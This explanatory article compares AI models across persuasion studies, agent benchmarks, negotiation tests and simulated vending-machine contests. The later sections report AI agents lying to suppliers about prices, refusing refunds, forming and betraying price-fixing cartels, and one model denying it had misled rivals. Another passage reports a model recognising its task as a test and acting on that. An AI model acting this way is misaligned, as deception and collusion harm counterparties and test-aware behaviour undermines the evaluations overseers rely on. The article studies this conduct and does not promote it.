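A commenter on a web forum suggested that Claude has a more coherent character than its rivals, with fewer competing drives and less anxiety to distract it from a task. Comparing different companies' models can't easily test this, because the models differ in many other ways. A developer could train two copies of one model that differ only in the character they are taught, and outsiders could try something similar with an open-weight model. Prompting a model to be calm would be easier, but it would test the effect of the instruction more than the effect of the training.

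The scaffold might also have suited Claude better. AI Village says it gives Gemini agents extra reminders, including one to always use the tool that Gemini 2.5 Pro had misused in the shop contest. Nobody knows what reminders would have helped o3. Running every model in both its own developer's scaffold and the Village's would show how much of Claude's lead depends on the scaffold.

There were also many Claude agents, including two of the four shopkeepers, so a random ordering of the shopkeepers would have put Claude first and second one time in six. Claude's wins were not independent either, because the same copies carried their memories and followers from one goal to the next.

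### Persuasion under controlled conditions

Perhaps Claude models are better at persuading people. Researchers have tested this explanation much better than the others, mostly in studies of political opinion where they randomly assign people to models and give every model the same job.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one model that was trying to change their minds, and rated their agreement again. The most persuasive model, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by 11.8 points compared with a control group. GPT-4.5 moved it by 10.5 points, Grok-3 by 9.1, and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by 8.6. The two versions of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained further in different ways,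 therefore differed more than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, the leading models of two rival companies. The study did not test any Claude model.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) included Claude. In two experiments with 19,145 people, seven models argued about the US minimum wage and about college tuition for illegal immigrants. The researchers measured how much each model raised the share of people who took its side.

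| Experiment | Strongest model | Weakest model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, many issues, four leading models | GPT-4o (March 2025), 11.8 points | GPT-4o (August 2024), 8.6 points | 1.4 |
| US, immigration, August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, 22.4 points | Grok 4, 18.8 points | 1.2 |
| US, minimum wage, August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, 15.9 points | GPT-4.1, 11.7 points | 1.4 |
| US, both issues, November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 18.7 points | Grok 4, 11.8 points | 1.6 |

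Points in the UK experiment measure movement along a scale, while points in the US experiments are percentages of people, so only the ratios are roughly comparable. Claude came first each time it took part, but not always by much. On the minimum wage in November, it moved 16.7% of people, GPT-5 14.5% and Grok 4 10.7%, each with a standard error of 1.4 points. Claude's lead over Grok is probably not noise, but its lead over GPT-5 could be.

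The models' ranking also depended on the instructions. When Chen and colleagues told the models only to persuade, GPT-5's effect was 20.4 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 17.4. When they told the models to rely on information, Claude's rose to 20.3 and GPT-5's fell to 11.0. These estimates are imprecise, but GPT-4.1 had also done worse with the information prompt in August.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* found no significant difference between model families, but it had only 12 results to compare, all from older GPT and Claude models, and could have missed a moderate gap.

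The best evidence on donations compares a model with people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence over a control conversation, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. The researchers picked this model because it had consistently done best in their earlier experiments on opinions, which also included models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. No other model tried to raise donations, so the result doesn't show how Claude compares with its peers at fundraising.

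The same project offers the strongest evidence that volume can persuade. In the opinion experiments, AI models wrote about 294 words per reply and elite human debaters wrote about 54. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models' advantage over debaters who had practised against them disappeared. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. But the participants had agreed to a conversation and were reading the replies. Most of the Claude agents' emails never reached a reader, so the claims in them could not persuade anyone.

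Persuasion also doesn't seem to require false claims. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues told one version of Llama to use fabricated information, and it became less accurate without becoming more persuasive. The more persuasive models did tend to make more false claims, but this may be changing. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a newer chatbot made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in the 2025 study, and 95.7% of its claims passed the accuracy threshold.

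The strongest model in the persuasion experiments was at most about 1.6 times as persuasive as the weakest, whereas Opus's profit in the shop contest was nearly six times Gemini's. Persuasiveness could therefore explain some of the variation in profit, but probably not most of it. In the persuasion experiments, the researchers gave every model an audience and a working chat window. In the shop contest, the agents had to open the shop, list the goods and find customers themselves, and Gemini and o3 lost most of their time on those tasks.

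## How far apart are models that plan and carry out long tasks alone?

The ability to plan and finish a long task might explain more of the difference in the shopkeepers' profits than persuasiveness does. Several tests isolate this ability better than the AI Village could, because each agent works alone, with no followers, old memories or helpful viewers, and the models usually share a scaffold.

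### Planning a route through 1,665 tools

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models 327 questions about a simulated retail business. To answer each one, an agent had to combine the right tools from a library of 1,665. It could find tools only by searching for a description of the kind it wanted, and each search returned up to 30.

Each tool takes some pieces of information and returns others. For example, a tool might take the names of a product and a shop and return whether the product is in stock. Suppose an agent knows a customer's name and has to find out about a refund. If the refund tool requires an order number, the agent has to realise that it needs one and look for another tool that supplies it. Every question takes at least five tool calls, and some take nine. The agent has up to 100 turns, and on each it can search, use a tool or give its answer. The library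 also contains decoys that resemble useful tools but have a warning in their descriptions.

Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 77.06% of the questions correctly and DeepSeek V4 Flash 63.08%. The other eight models scored below 53%. The median was 11%, midway between Llama 3.3 70B (19%) and GPT-5.4 Mini (3%), but that mostly reflects which models were tested. Half of the ten were fairly small and scored about 3% or less, and none was a Claude model. The four strongest models searched in quite different ways.

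| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 77% | 63% | 52% | 52% |
| Turns per question | 20 | 31 | 58 | 23 |
| Searches per tool call | 1.6 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 2.7 |
| New kinds of information found by searching | 27 | 25 | 25 | 21 |
| Share of information obtained that was relevant | 91% | 66% | 85% | 73% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash took three times as many turns as Gemini 3.1 Pro and found slightly less. DeepSeek beat GPT-5.4 even though more of its tool calls were irrelevant, perhaps because it had found more material in its searches.

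An agent can search forward, for tools that use what it already knows, or backward, for tools that produce what it needs. Llama 3.1 8B made about 17 forward searches for each backward one and answered nothing correctly. The models that did better searched backward more often (a correlation of 0.80). But there were only ten models, and half scored near zero, so the correlation mainly reflects the difference between weak and strong models. It doesn't prove that more backward searching would have helped any of them.

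In failed runs, 78% of the tool calls that made no progress came after the agent had found a tool that would have helped, so finding tools wasn't the main problem. The agents tended to use tools from their latest searches, but the useful one had often turned up several searches earlier. In 72% of GPT-5.4's failures, the agent made some progress, then took a useless step and never made progress again.

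Liu and colleagues also replaced some useful tools with broken ones. When only the longest route to the answer still worked, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to 11%. Tools that failed without an error message, such as a refund tool that returned "tuna" as the refund status, hurt performance most. Telling agents to keep going after a wrong answer raised most models' scores by less than five points.

### Three hours at a command line

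In the retail test, each step was a short request to a tool. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on longer tasks, which the agents worked on by typing commands and writing programs. The 77 tasks include repairing software that analyses climate data, rewriting three programming libraries from outlines, and surviving as long as possible against a superhuman chess program. In 30 tasks, the agent sees what a scientific program does in six cases and has to write one that behaves the same way in three hidden cases. Agents had up to three hours per task. Thirteen models ran in the same scaffold, but the two Gemini models ran in a different one, so their scores are less comparable.

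A run earns partial credit from 0 to 1 and counts as solved at 0.95. GPT-6 Astra solved 37 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 32, and Kimi K3 solved 17. The middle-ranked model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, solved no more than 12.

Astra and Sol were closer on partial credit, averaging 0.69 and 0.67. That is a lead of 3% for Astra, which solved 16% more tasks than Sol. On the 47 tasks that did not involve copying a hidden program, DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged 0.53, almost the same as Astra's 0.54, although it solved at most 12 tasks in the whole test. On the copying tasks, agents often did most of the work and still failed. The average across all models was 0.65 with partial credit but only 0.22 when the program had to pass outright. The number of solved tasks is a better guide than partial credit unless a person will finish the job.

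Astra's five-task lead over Sol is uncertain. It came entirely from the copying tasks, where Astra solved 24 and Sol 18, while Sol led 14 to 13 on the other tasks. Each model attempted each task only once. If the two models' results are independent, the standard error of the difference is about six tasks, which is larger than the lead. Luck is a much less plausible explanation for the gap between Sol's 32 tasks and Kimi K3's 17.

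Some of the differences lower in the ranking come from speed. Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 needed a median of 58 steps to solve a task, fewer than Sol's 68, but it took over two minutes per step. It came fourth with a three-hour limit and would have come ninth with a one-hour limit. The limit mattered much less for Astra, which solved nearly all of its tasks within the first hour. Fast replies don't fully explain Astra's result, because it also solved 22 tasks within 50 steps, compared with 14 for Sol and at most 10 for any other model.

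In the first 40 steps of the copying tasks, about a third of Astra's commands wrote or edited files and 28% repeated an earlier command, compared with 14% and 50% for Sol. Across all the models, runs with more editing tended to score higher, and runs with long streaks of repeated commands tended to score lower. But among runs that used the full three hours and still failed, these habits weren't reliably linked to how far a run got.

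The scaffold helped the agents by checking their work whenever they reported that they had finished, and sending them back if they had not. Astra typically made its first such report after seven minutes, and it averaged 24 on tasks it never solved. Without the automatic check, a user would have received a lot of unfinished work. Several weaker models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, often worked for at least an hour and a half before first reporting that they had finished.

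Li and colleagues estimate that, given equal time, each task cost $397 with Astra, $68 with Sol and under $4 with hy4, at list prices without discounts for repeated text. A buyer with a fixed budget could reasonably prefer Sol, or run a cheaper model several times and keep the best result if the results can be checked.

### Projects from 55 professions

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,490 tasks in 55 fields from more than 250 experts, who contributed projects they had already completed, often over days or weeks. When the paper appeared, 323 tasks were still awaiting a final check. Only 150 of the 1,490 tasks are public, to make it harder for developers to train models on the answers.

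The agent gets a computer with the software a professional would use, and has to work with both graphical programs and a command line. One example task is to move a running cheetah from one video into another, which involves tracking the animal, cutting it out frame by frame and matching the colors. A program then compares the agent's output with the expert's or checks it against fixed criteria.

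The best combination in the paper was GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's programming scaffold. It had solved 82% of an older set of command-line tasks, but it passed fewer than half of the paper's easiest tasks and under 10% of the hardest. All the combinations of model and scaffold averaged below 1% on the hardest tasks. Some used other scaffolds, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, so the ranking compares whole agents more than models.

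In newer results from July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 53.6, 13.1 points above Claude Fable 5, which puts Fable 5 at 40.5 (quoted in Willison, 2026, *GPT-5.6*). The two smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, also beat Fable 5, at around a sixteenth of the cost.

Willison points out that Fable 5 beat Sol by 80% to 64.6% on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test. A day before the launch, OpenAI had estimated in an article that about 30% of the test's tasks were broken. The criticism was fair, since Dan and colleagues later repaired or discarded most of the same tasks. But the two results rank the models in opposite orders, and a company launching a model can choose which to present first.

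### A year with a vending machine

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is much closer to the Village's shop contest. The agent runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year, and its score is the money in its bank account at the end. Andon Labs also lets AI models run real vending machines, and based some of the simulation's difficulties on what went wrong there.

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine's location. If it can't pay this fee for more than ten days in a row, the run ends early. It searches the internet for suppliers, orders by email, moves deliveries from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or try to substitute different goods after agreeing to a deal, and even honest ones charge as much as they can. Deliveries arrive late, reliable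 suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds at any time. The agent has tools for keeping notes and setting reminders.

A full year in Vending-Bench 2 takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. A slide at the AI Engineer developers' conference (2026) lists about 2,000 turns for the test, compared with 175 or fewer for well-known tests of programming, computer use and customer service.

Andon Labs normally reports the average of five runs per model, but it used six for the models in its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The most recent standings come from 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item from mid-November. In those standings, Gemini 4 Carbon is ahead of GPT-6 Astra, and Claude Fable 5.2 is twelfth. The table combines these figures with Andon Labs' September results and omits some models that ranked between the ones shown.

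| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (12th) | $9,628 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 |

Carbon leads Astra by $970, less than the $1,074 margin Andon Labs gives for Astra's score alone, so it isn't clear which is better. The $245 gap between Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 is even less conclusive, because their margins are $2,094 and $1,181. Astra's lead of more than $4,000 over Opus 5 is more likely to reflect a real difference. Scores in the middle of the full leaderboard are well below those of these four models. The leaderboard had 63 entries in September, including many superseded models, and the tenth had $7,343. Grok 4.3, an older model, lost most of its starting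 money and finished with $35.

Even the best results are below what a strong human strategy could earn. Andon Labs estimates that amount at roughly $63,000 for the year, about four times Carbon's balance, according to the research group Epoch AI. The estimate assumes the strategy is carried out well, and an ordinary person running the machine might earn much less.

### What separated good years from bad ones

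According to Andon Labs, the best models tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year and to get good prices, either by haggling persistently or by finding better suppliers. An agent that slows down late in the year still pays the daily fee, whether or not the machine is full.

Fable 5.2 had trouble with prices. Its orders were too small to qualify for wholesale rates, and it bargained weakly, paying 40% more for the same goods. For a drink that sells for $2.50 and should cost $1.25, that cuts the profit by 40%. Fable 5.2 also had trouble remembering things.

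Fable 5.2 also identified the task as a test. It recalled details of the Vending-Bench paper, such as how the simulation calculates demand, and treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as test questions. It was partly right, because the simulation does include dishonest suppliers and unexpected refunds. Andon Labs thinks the resulting caution explains only part of the low score, but a model that treated the business as real might have ordered more.

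Some models got better prices by lying. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a second supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its own supplier had just refused. The second supplier matched that price. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 also lied to suppliers, and Grok refused most refunds. A real owner might object to this behavior, but the score measures only money. Andon Labs reports that GPT-6 Astra never lied, so lying wasn't necessary for a high score.

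These explanations come from reading the records of finished runs, and nobody has measured how much each habit affects earnings. Andon Labs could measure the effect of bargaining by repeating the test with the same fixed wholesale prices for every model. If Fable 5.2 then earned nearly as much as Astra, worse bargaining would explain most of the original gap between them.

The simulation also supplies customers, whereas the Village's shopkeepers had to find their own. In *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a newer test from Andon Labs, agents think up their own businesses and try to make a profit in the real world. By early December 2026, one business, Santa Picked Up, had made four sales and lost $177, and another, Same Day Funeral Programs, had made two sales and lost $503. Running a stocked machine in a fixed location is evidently easier than starting a business from nothing.

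### Does the same model always win?

No model has led on all of these tests, and few have taken all of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro won the retail test but solved at most 12 of the 77 command-line tasks, where it ran in a different scaffold from most other models. GPT-5.6 Sol came second on the command-line tasks and beat Fable 5 on the professional projects, but in September it made less money running a vending business than two Claude models did.

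GDPx, a more recent test from the research company SemiAnalysis, has 206 difficult tasks in fields such as programming, finance, law and biology. Among the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 12%, Gemini 4 Carbon 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra 9.6%, according to Playtech's *Google dă lovitura cu Gemini 4 Carbon*, an article on a Romanian technology site.

| | Command-line tasks | Vending machine | GDPx |
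|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 1st | 2nd |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | below 12th | 1st |

Astra comes closest to being an all-round leader, but Opus 5.5's results show how much the choice of task can matter. Its weak year with the vending machine would have been hard to predict from general tests. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Carbon scored 59, Opus 5.5 58 and Astra 57 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from nine evaluations. Yet Carbon earned nearly 80% more than Opus 5.5 from the vending machine. Artificial Analysis also found that Carbon was worse at programming than Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, and worse at knowledge work than three other models, including Grok 4.7.

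The winners' margins were smaller in the repeatable tests than in the Village's shop contest, where Claude Opus 4 made 85% more profit than the runner-up. In the repeatable tests, the best model beat the second by 22% in retail questions answered, 16% in command-line tasks solved and 6% in the vending machine's final balance. The gaps are larger between the top few models and the middle of the field, which includes older and cheaper models.

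Even the order of the top models can depend on whether refusals count as failures. When SemiAnalysis left out the GDPx tasks on cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment, Astra moved into first place, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also overtook Carbon. This is partly because some developers train or restrict their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal scores the same as being unable to do the task.

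## Does the stronger model win when models bargain and compete?

Every agent in the long-task tests worked alone. When two agents haggle over a price, one's gain is the other's loss, so a slightly better model could come out ahead in deal after deal. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an unusually clean test of this, because the stronger model was assigned at random and the goods were real.

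### A market in an office

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees in San Francisco let Claude agents buy and sell belongings for them. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, what prices they had in mind and how the agent should haggle. The answers went into the agent's prompt, and each agent got $100 to spend. The agents then advertised and bargained on Slack, and nobody could step in until the market closed.

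Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel, with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and people handed over the goods agreed in its 186 deals, which were worth just over $4,000.

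Many participants had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, so Anthropic could compare the same person, with the same goods and instructions, under both models. Opus completed 2.07 more deals per person than Haiku. If the models were equally good, a difference that large would occur in about one in a thousand experiments. The average person took part in only five or six deals per market, so the difference is also large in practical terms. Some of the extra deals may have come at the expense of Haiku users, since each item could sell only once.

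Opus also got better prices. For the same item, it earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each amount is about a fifth of the median price ($12) or an eighth of the mean ($20.05). These price estimates are a little less certain than the result for the number of deals, because the experiment assigned models at random, but not trading partners. If Opus was better at finding keen buyers, part of the $2.68 comes from searching rather than haggling, though the seller still receives the full amount.

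Some individual price gaps were much larger. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and competing buyers pushed the price to $65, while Haiku asked $40 and came down to $35.

Opus did not have a clear advantage on every measure. An item was 6.6 percentage points more likely to sell if Opus was selling it, but this narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.057). Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect either. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, mainly because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews. After accounting for that, the difference was about $1, which could be chance. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less. However, people chose these instructions themselves, and with a sample of 69, the study could easily have missed a moderate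 effect.

The Haiku users don't seem to have noticed their disadvantage. After the markets closed, participants reviewed their results from all four markets without knowing which model had represented them in each. On a scale where 4 meant a fair deal for both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had used both models in the mixed markets and ranked the results, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's.

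This is weaker evidence than it looks. The difference would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 of the 28 had preferred Opus, so the survey could easily have missed a real preference. The goods people got also differed between markets, and a person could reasonably prefer the market where Haiku overpaid by a few dollars for something they really wanted.

### Bargaining between rival companies' models

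Opus and Haiku come from the same company. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) also paired models from different companies, and there the stronger model's advantage was much less reliable. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each, a manufacturer that makes a product for $30 bargains with a shop that can resell it for $60. They have ten rounds of offers to agree on a quantity and total payment, and only the shop knows whether demand will be about 80 units or about 40.

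When both models come from the same company, the results resemble those of Project Deal. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 bought from the weaker GPT-5-mini, it took 52% of the joint profit. When they switched roles, GPT-5-mini got only 35%. GPT-5.2 earned $931 per deal as the seller, compared with $680 for GPT-5-mini, partly because it held out longer before agreeing.

Liang and Xu then had each company's strongest model bargain with the other two. The table shows each model's average share of the joint profit.

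| Model | As buyer | As seller |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Max | 60% | 27% |

Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was good at finding profitable contracts. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, Qwen3-Max reached contracts worth 98.7% of the largest possible joint profit, slightly more than GPT-5.2 did. But getting a good share of that profit is a different skill. Qwen did fairly well as a buyer but gave most of the profit away as a seller.

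The stronger models did reliably avoid deals that would lose them money, which every agent had instructions to refuse. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, the weakest models from each company broke this rule or miscalculated in 19% of negotiations overall, and the strongest models never did. Nearly all of these bad deals came from two older models that don't reason before answering. When the strongest models bargained with each other, only 3 of 1,440 deals lost money for one side, and Qwen was the seller in all three.

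Instructions also mattered far more than in Project Deal. Each prompt set the agent's patience with a number for how quickly a deal lost value with delay. Among the three strongest models, the buyer's share was 46% when the seller was more patient and 81% when the buyer was. In games between copies of the same model, patience explained about 14% of the variation in how the agents split the profit, and the strength of the model explained about 1%. A precise figure for delay may give an agent more usable information than a request to drive a hard bargain.

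A model's share depends on its opponent, so a ranking is fairer when every model faces the same one. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TERMS-Bench, a test in which 13 models each played 1,800 negotiations over a single price against the same simulated opponent. A program decides the opponent's offers from a hidden price limit, a level of urgency and a bargaining style, and a language model only puts those decisions into words.

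Every model except the old GPT-4o-mini closed a deal more than 93% of the time when one was possible. The models differed in the prices they got. A model's score is its share of the available gain, which is the distance between the lowest price the seller would accept and the highest the buyer would pay. Suppose a seller would take $10 for something that the buyer values at $20. The last column of the table shows what each model would pay as the buyer if it got its average share.

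| Model | Share of the available gain | Price paid |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | $13.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66% | $13.40 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61% | $13.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | $14.69 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19% | $18.11 |

GPT-4o-mini's share was low partly because it failed to close many deals. It did worse than a simple rule that got 39% by moving 30% of the way towards its own limit with each offer. Among the leading models, Opus 4.6 beat its successor, so newer models weren't always better.

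Learning about the other side helped surprisingly little. All 13 models got less when the opponent's messages gave honest hints about its attitude than when they gave few hints. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly messages led the models to concede too much, while messages that applied pressure disrupted their bargaining. Telling Opus 4.7 exactly how likely each hidden trait was closed only 1% of the gap between its results and those of the best possible strategy.

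*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from simulated car sales between two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. When the seller was told what the buyer cared about most, it understood the information correctly but used it to please the buyer. The buyer ended up better off and the seller worse off. The final price also followed the first price either side mentioned much more closely than it followed the agents' real preferences. This fits the sale of the ruby, where Opus opened $20 higher than Haiku and ended $30 higher, although other buyers' bids also helped raise the price.

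### Winning the votes of beaten rivals

Murphy (2026), in *Agent Island*, describes a game of the same name with rules based on the television contest *Survivor*. An agent needs the goodwill of the players it has helped to eliminate because they choose the winner, whereas a hard bargainer doesn't need its opponent's goodwill once the deal is done.

Seven models play under invented names. In each round, every player picks another for a private conversation, then makes a speech to the whole group about why it should stay. The players then vote in secret, and the one with the most votes is eliminated. After five rounds, the two remaining players each make a final speech, and the five eliminated players vote for one of them.

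Murphy ran 999 seven-player games, with players drawn at random from 49 models. GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%. If all seven players were equally good, each would win about 14%.

Win rates alone can mislead, because some models face tougher opponents than others. Murphy therefore ranked the models with the Plackett–Luce rule, which gives each model a skill, λ. A player's chance of winning is its own skill divided by the sum of all the players' skills:

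P(player i wins) = λᵢ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ₇)

A computer then estimates the skills that best fit the results of all the games. Beating a strong player raises a model's estimated skill more than beating a weak one. Only the ratios between skills matter, since doubling every skill wouldn't change any model's chance of winning. A model that hasn't played yet has an assumed skill of about 1.

GPT-5.5's estimated skill was 5.64, GPT-5.2's was 3.10 and GPT-5.3-Codex's was 2.86. In a contest between just GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5's chance of winning would be 5.64 / (5.64 + 3.10), or about 65%. Its chance in a full game depends heavily on the other players, as a few invented line-ups show.

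| GPT-5.5's opponents | Sum of all skills | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 8.74 | 65% |
| Six players with skill 1 | 11.64 | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 and five players with skill 1 | 13.74 | 41% |
| Six players as good as GPT-5.2 | 24.24 | 23% |

GPT-5.5 would be the most likely winner in every row, but in the last row it would still lose more than three games out of four. Murphy puts the probability that GPT-5.5 is a better player than GPT-5.2 at more than 99%. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex are too close to tell which is better.

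However, in finals between models from two different companies, eliminated players were 8.3 percentage points more likely than other voters to vote for a finalist from their own company. The difference was 15.7 points for OpenAI finalists and 3.7 points for Anthropic finalists, though the Anthropic difference could be chance. The names in the game didn't reveal which company had made each model, so voters may have been drawn to a familiar way of writing or arguing.

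This bias probably helped GPT-5.5 a little. If two of the five voters were OpenAI models, the bias would add about a third of a vote on average, which could change the result of a close final. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex are also OpenAI models and would have benefited too, so the bias can't explain why GPT-5.5 finished so far ahead of them. It's a bigger problem for comparisons between companies. The Plackett–Luce rule assumes that a model's skill stays the same whoever else is playing, and Murphy acknowledges that the voting results cast doubt on this.

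OpenAI models took the top three places in Agent Island, ahead of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which both bargained better than GPT-5.5 in TERMS-Bench. Getting a good price from one opponent and staying popular in a group of seven seem to be fairly different skills.

### Vending machines side by side

Vending-Bench Arena combines bargaining with competition. It uses Andon Labs' simulated vending business, but with several agents running machines at the same location. They can undercut each other's prices, trade goods, send money and exchange emails. Each agent is still scored on its own final balance, so rivals keep an agreement only as long as both want to.

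In July 2026, Andon Labs ran Claude Opus 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in a simulated vending competition. Opus came second with about $7,000, behind Sol with about $7,400 and ahead of Kimi with about $3,200, according to TechFeed's summary of an article from the news site RuntimeWire. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reported that Opus finished with the highest balance, $11,182, but Andon Labs lists that figure as Opus's average from runs without rivals.

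For the September contest, Andon Labs published both sets of figures itself.

| Contest | Model | Alone | In the Arena | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 | −23% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 | −37% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |
| September 2026 | Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |

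All five models earned less with rivals next to them, as expected when machines compete for the same customers. GPT-6 Sol, which had the best solo score in September, clearly won that month's competition, taking three of the four games. The solo scores did not predict the other places well. Running alone, Grok had earned $1,300 more than Opus 5.5, but it finished slightly behind Opus 5.5 in the Arena. In July, Opus 5 fell from first place alone to second in the Arena, but this may not mean much, because its solo lead over Sol was smaller than the margin of error on its own score.

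### Did misconduct earn the money?

LampLighter's *AI Got Downright Ruthless When Told to Run a Vending Machine* (2026) reproduces a post in which TechCrunch promoted its story about the July results by saying that Opus 5 had "lied and colluded its way to become the best AI capitalist ever". Collusion can't explain Opus's solo record, since it had nobody to collude with. It did collude in the Arena, but it lost to Sol there.

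Agreements between sellers can raise prices. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes an earlier Arena contest in which Opus 4.6 got its rivals to coordinate and the price of bottled water rose to $3. Opus 4.6 also steered competitors to expensive suppliers and months later denied doing so.

The agents kept breaking these agreements. According to Inc. Russia, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed in July that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle, which cost them $1.50. As soon as the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, and Opus matched that price the next day. Sol then complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty for Opus.

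Cheating was tempting but didn't pay for long. Suppose 30 customers a day buy water, all from the cheapest machine. If three machines charge $2.15, each sells 10 bottles and makes a $6.50 profit. If one cuts its price to $2.14, it sells all 30 bottles and makes $19.20. Once the others match that price, each sells 10 bottles again and makes $6.40. Cheating raises profit for only a day, and it gives rivals a reason to distrust the cheater's next offer.

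In the July contest, Opus broke 11 agreements, Sol broke two and Kimi broke one. The order of the final balances doesn't match these counts, but that doesn't prove betrayal was useless. One well-timed betrayal could bring in more than several clumsy ones, and the winner had broken at least one agreement.

Lying to suppliers has a more obvious benefit, since it got Opus 5.5 cheaper soda in one solo run. In another, the model multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower prices for months. Andon Labs counts a false price as a lie only if the true figure was in front of the model at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up.

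If such lies explained the high scores, the models that lied should have earned more, but four models from spring and early summer 2026 don't fit this pattern well.

| Model | Conduct | Alone | In the Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | lied to suppliers, denied refunds | $10,937 | lost to GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | no deception | $7,524 | beat Opus 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | some price-fixing, no deception found | outside the top ten | did worse than its predecessor |
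| Claude Fable 5 | lied to a supplier, started price-fixing | outside the top ten | – |

The top ten here is the one from September, when tenth place was worth $7,343.

The two Opus models are the best evidence that deception helps a model make money. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that behaved better than its predecessors but performed worse. The company's short notice, *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), calls its results "much worse" than those of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. It also describes Opus 4.8 as scared of getting caught. The model may therefore have been cautious in general, which could have cost it money in ways unrelated to lying.

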